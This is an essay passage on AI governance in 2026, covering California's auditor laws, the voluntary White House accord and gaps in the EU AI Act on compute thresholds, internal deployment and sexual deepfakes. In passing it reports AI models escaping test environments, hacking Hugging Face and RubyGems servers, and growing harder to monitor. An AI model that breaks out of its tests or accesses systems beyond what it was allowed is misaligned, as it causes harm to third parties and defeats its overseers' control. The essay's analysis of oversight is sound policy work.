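California has begun to deal with the lack of independent checks. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws regulate auditors but do not require any company to hire one, so CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, overstates them. An audit may still help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

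From January 2029, only registered auditors may assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or have a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might have trouble meeting that standard if it wanted to audit Anthropic under SB 53. Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential that designates them as "independent verification organizations".

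The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared separate rules in California while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. On September 18 Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. His order also raises the possibility of placing the credentialed organisations inside frontier AI companies.

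Gallagher objects to audits because they cannot make up for empty standards. An auditor checking a company's compliance with SB 53 has to use the company's own framework. If that framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the company will probably pass, and the public may trust the result more than it should.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois has adopted a similar approach and will add audits from 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June to build a federal law from the measures in all three states, a plan it called "reverse federalism". A federal law could extend these duties, along with their gaps, to the whole country, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

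### The accord's 308 words

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

The accord has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent auditor or evaluator do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording describes the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53's reporting rule, and it applies whether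 or not anyone is hurt.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. When CFIUS negotiates an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official found promising ideas in the accord but nothing that makes its terms meet those requirements.

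The accord's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. For example, a company that never hires an auditor can still believe that it should. The former official found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

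The accord is slightly firmer than this criticism suggests, because it also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but it doesn't explain how anyone would check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

Finding this weakness took legal knowledge and hardly any knowledge of AI. "Should" creates no duty, however capable a model is, so the objection will still apply as models improve. The former official's advantage was experience in writing agreements with companies that might prefer not to keep them. If a later version made "robust" controls mandatory, critics would need to know what models can do to judge whether a company's controls were robust.

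Sarah Myers West of the research group AI Now told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden in 2023. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that evaluators whom a company employs or hires are vulnerable to pressure.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. It argued that the accord keeps the flexibility that a fast-moving industry needs, lets companies choose auditors without government licensing, and might reveal faulty procedures before they cause harm. It also said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them publicly. This depends on the wording that the former CFIUS official criticised, since the FTC would have a better case against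 a company that said it was "committed to doing this" than against one that only stated a belief about what companies should do.

Cato also noted that the accord does not bind new companies that never signed it, and that smaller developers had no say in rules that may later become the industry standard. It added that the accord does not settle who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the government could respond to a failure with export controls instead of a fine. Cato worried that this leaves the executive branch free to punish companies with little justification, while the former CFIUS official worried that nobody could compel the companies to do anything. Both problems could exist at once, because the accord does not define a violation or its consequences. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated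 Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies.

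## The EU AI Act: compute thresholds, internal use and sexualised images

Unlike the White House accord, the European Union's AI Act gives a regulator power over AI companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate the most advanced models, demand safeguards, and restrict or recall a model sold in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

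Outsiders found a large gap in the Act while it was still a draft. In April 2021, the Commission proposed to regulate AI by its use, with strict rules for uses like screening job applicants and none for spam filters. That August, the Future of Life Institute and others warned that the draft did not deal with general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Uuk (2026), who works at the institute, gives this account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The dates support his account, since EU governments first considered separate treatment for such models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

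The final law gives every developer of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Critics have since found two gaps in the rules for when these duties begin, and a third in the Act's list of banned uses.

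### A threshold based on training compute

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Legislators needed a measure they could apply before anyone had tested the model. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it from its plans. The figure also doesn't depend on which tests the company chooses or how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities. In 2023 compute was a fairly good guide to capability, because new generations of models had mostly come from much larger training runs.

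The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, describe compute as one relevant approximation of what a model can do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act also recognises other influences on systemic risk, such as a model's autonomy and its access to tools. A developer can increase both without training the model further.

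Developers can also make a model more capable without a much larger training run. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, as Google does with Deep Think. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on text generated by a larger one, which can take far less compute than training the small model to the same skills from scratch.

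An invented example shows how these methods interact with the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Running the model takes about 2 × *N* operations per token. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then improves it twice:

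| Stage | Total training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Reasoning training, which adds 10% | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Longer reasoning in use: 100,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000 | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |

The last step adds nothing to the total because it isn't training, although the model now uses about a hundred times as much computation per answer.

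Distillation can produce an even lower figure. Suppose a second company has a model with 500 billion parameters that it trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. The company uses this model to generate a trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 operations. It then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The small model's total is 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, though it may have picked up much of the larger model's skill. The total includes generating the trillion tokens because the recitals count synthetic data generation, but the recitals do not mention the computation that trained the larger model.

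In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model. Both were almost certainly above the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption applied to both. But the comparison is good evidence that training compute is no longer a reliable measure of how capable models are relative to each other, so a compute threshold could miss a dangerous model.

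Epoch AI had to estimate these figures because OpenAI does not publish them. The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

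The Act provides two remedies for a badly placed threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold itself.

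Designation works well for a famous model that falls below the threshold. It is less likely to help with an obscure one, because somebody has to notice the model and test it first, whereas the presumption applies automatically. The Commission could instead lower the threshold, but to catch the distilled model in the example it would have to go below 2.2 × 10^24, which would also bring in many larger but less capable models. California's SB 53, with a threshold ten times as high as the EU's, is even more likely to miss such a model.

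### Models that stay inside the company

Even a model far above the threshold may fall outside the Act if its developer never releases it, because most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Apollo Research has argued since 2025 that this leaves it unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment, and one of its researchers sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

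The question matters because companies often use their best models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites METR's study of four companies in early 2026, which found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

The argument that internal use escapes the Act depends on the difference between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a working tool built around it, such as a coding agent. Under the article on the Act's scope, the Act applies to a system when a company places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself can therefore argue that it has not triggered the Act's duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose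 model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo finds the opposite reading more persuasive. Employees almost always use a model through a system, and a recital treats a company's own model as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Suppose a company gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model. The agent is a system supplied for the company's own use in the EU, so the model counts as placed on the market. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act could apply to a company's weaker, specialised AI tools but exempt the general-purpose models that are more likely to be dangerous.

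If the agent's only users were engineers in San Francisco, the company would not be putting it into service in the EU. The Act can still apply to a foreign system when its output is used in the EU, for instance if the San Francisco office sends the agent's research to Dublin. It is unclear how broadly regulators or courts would apply this rule.

The same recital also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A coding agent that helps build the next commercial model would probably not qualify. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which makes the exemption even less useful to a frontier developer. But recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot override them.

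The Commission's guidelines support broader coverage. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes, presumably those outside the recital's exemption. The guidelines are the Commission's opinion, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, also mentions internal use. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and may go ahead with a model's development or use only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

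These duties apply along a model's "entire lifecycle", including development before release. That is broader than OpenAI's framework, in which most duties begin with deployment. However, the Code cannot extend these duties to models that the Act doesn't cover.

Two research exemptions limit that scope. The first covers models or systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory science under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, a small model trained to study deception might be exempt, but an agent that improves the company's next commercial model would not be.

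The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. This one matters most for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released, so the exemption is a weak defence for OpenAI's handling of that model. The research model that caused most of the damage was never meant for release, so the exemption may well apply to it if OpenAI had not put it into service internally.

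There is an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as deliberately trying out a system outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had intended its tests to stay inside one, so the exception may not cover a test that ended in a real company's servers.

Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies test or use internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Lawyers cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and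 its main concepts are about products entering a market.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, the Commission could perhaps argue that the two are versions of a single model, which the Act covers. Outsiders don't know whether they share a pre-training run. The Commission has also concluded that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped their tests and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. This conclusion implies that the Commission already considers at least some testing to be covered.

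The Commission is probably right about tests of models that a company has released or is preparing to release. Its case is much weaker for a research model that its developer never deliberately lets out of the test environment. The Commission's strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, would also not help much with a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and is now using a different one. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem.

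### Grok and the missing ban

The third gap came to public attention in January 2026, when people used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. One victim was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, whom Grok depicted in a bikini. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the chatbot contributed to millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images, some of them of minors.

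Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists eight uses of AI that the Act already banned outright, including social scoring and detecting employees' emotions. None of these bans covered tools that undress people in photographs. From August 2026 the Act would require labels on deepfakes, but labels would do little to help the people depicted.

That same month, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation into X, the social network that includes Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law regulates online platforms, so it is a poor fit for a small "nudification" app that sells its service directly to users. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Entrevue that the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps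 the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

He and other members of parliament got the chance because the EU was already amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus was mainly meant to simplify the rules and postpone some of them, including those for high-risk systems, which moved to December 2027 and August 2028. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, initiated the ban on sexualised deepfakes, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Legislators approved the package in May 2026, and the ban took effect on December 2, less than 11 months after the Grok scandal.

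The ban covers images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer a system designed to produce such content, and a general-purpose image tool must have adequate safeguards against producing it. The ban also covers deliberately using AI to produce this content. It does not affect lawful nudity. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

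The rule on safeguards leaves the most room for argument, and it matters most for Grok, which xAI did not design to undress people. If users make a million such requests and a filter blocks 99% of them, the tool still produces 10,000 images. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies do not yet have a final version.

The definition may also be too narrow for some of the images that prompted it. A picture of a politician in a bikini is sexualised, but it may not show intimate parts or sexual activity. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), notes that ideas of intimacy vary between cultures. She also thinks the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that victims must show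 they are identifiable in the image, which could make it harder for some to get protection.

This gap took the least specialised knowledge to find. Anyone could see what Grok produced and then check that the Act's list of banned uses did not mention it. Finding the problem with the compute threshold required knowing how developers train models and being able to estimate figures that companies keep secret. Finding the uncertainty about internal use took close legal reading but hardly any technical knowledge beyond the fact that companies use powerful models before releasing them.

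Of these gaps, legislators closed the one with visible victims. Images of real people probably did more to persuade them than a disputed definition could, but a ban on one kind of tool is also easier to write than a better measure of capability. The scandal showed only what one released product did, and outsiders could not have found a problem the same way in a model that only the company could use.

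### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began. On July 31, officials said that both companies had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training data summaries they were required to publish but had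 not.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's account of the report. In November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

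If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments for this and says it is in close contact with both companies about them. Brando Benifei, who led the parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing. By early December, the Commission was not known to have fined a developer or restricted a model under the rules for general-purpose AI.

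On December 2, the first day of the deepfake ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office is responsible for systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X, and national authorities are responsible for most independent apps. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their authorities, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on December 2, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation.
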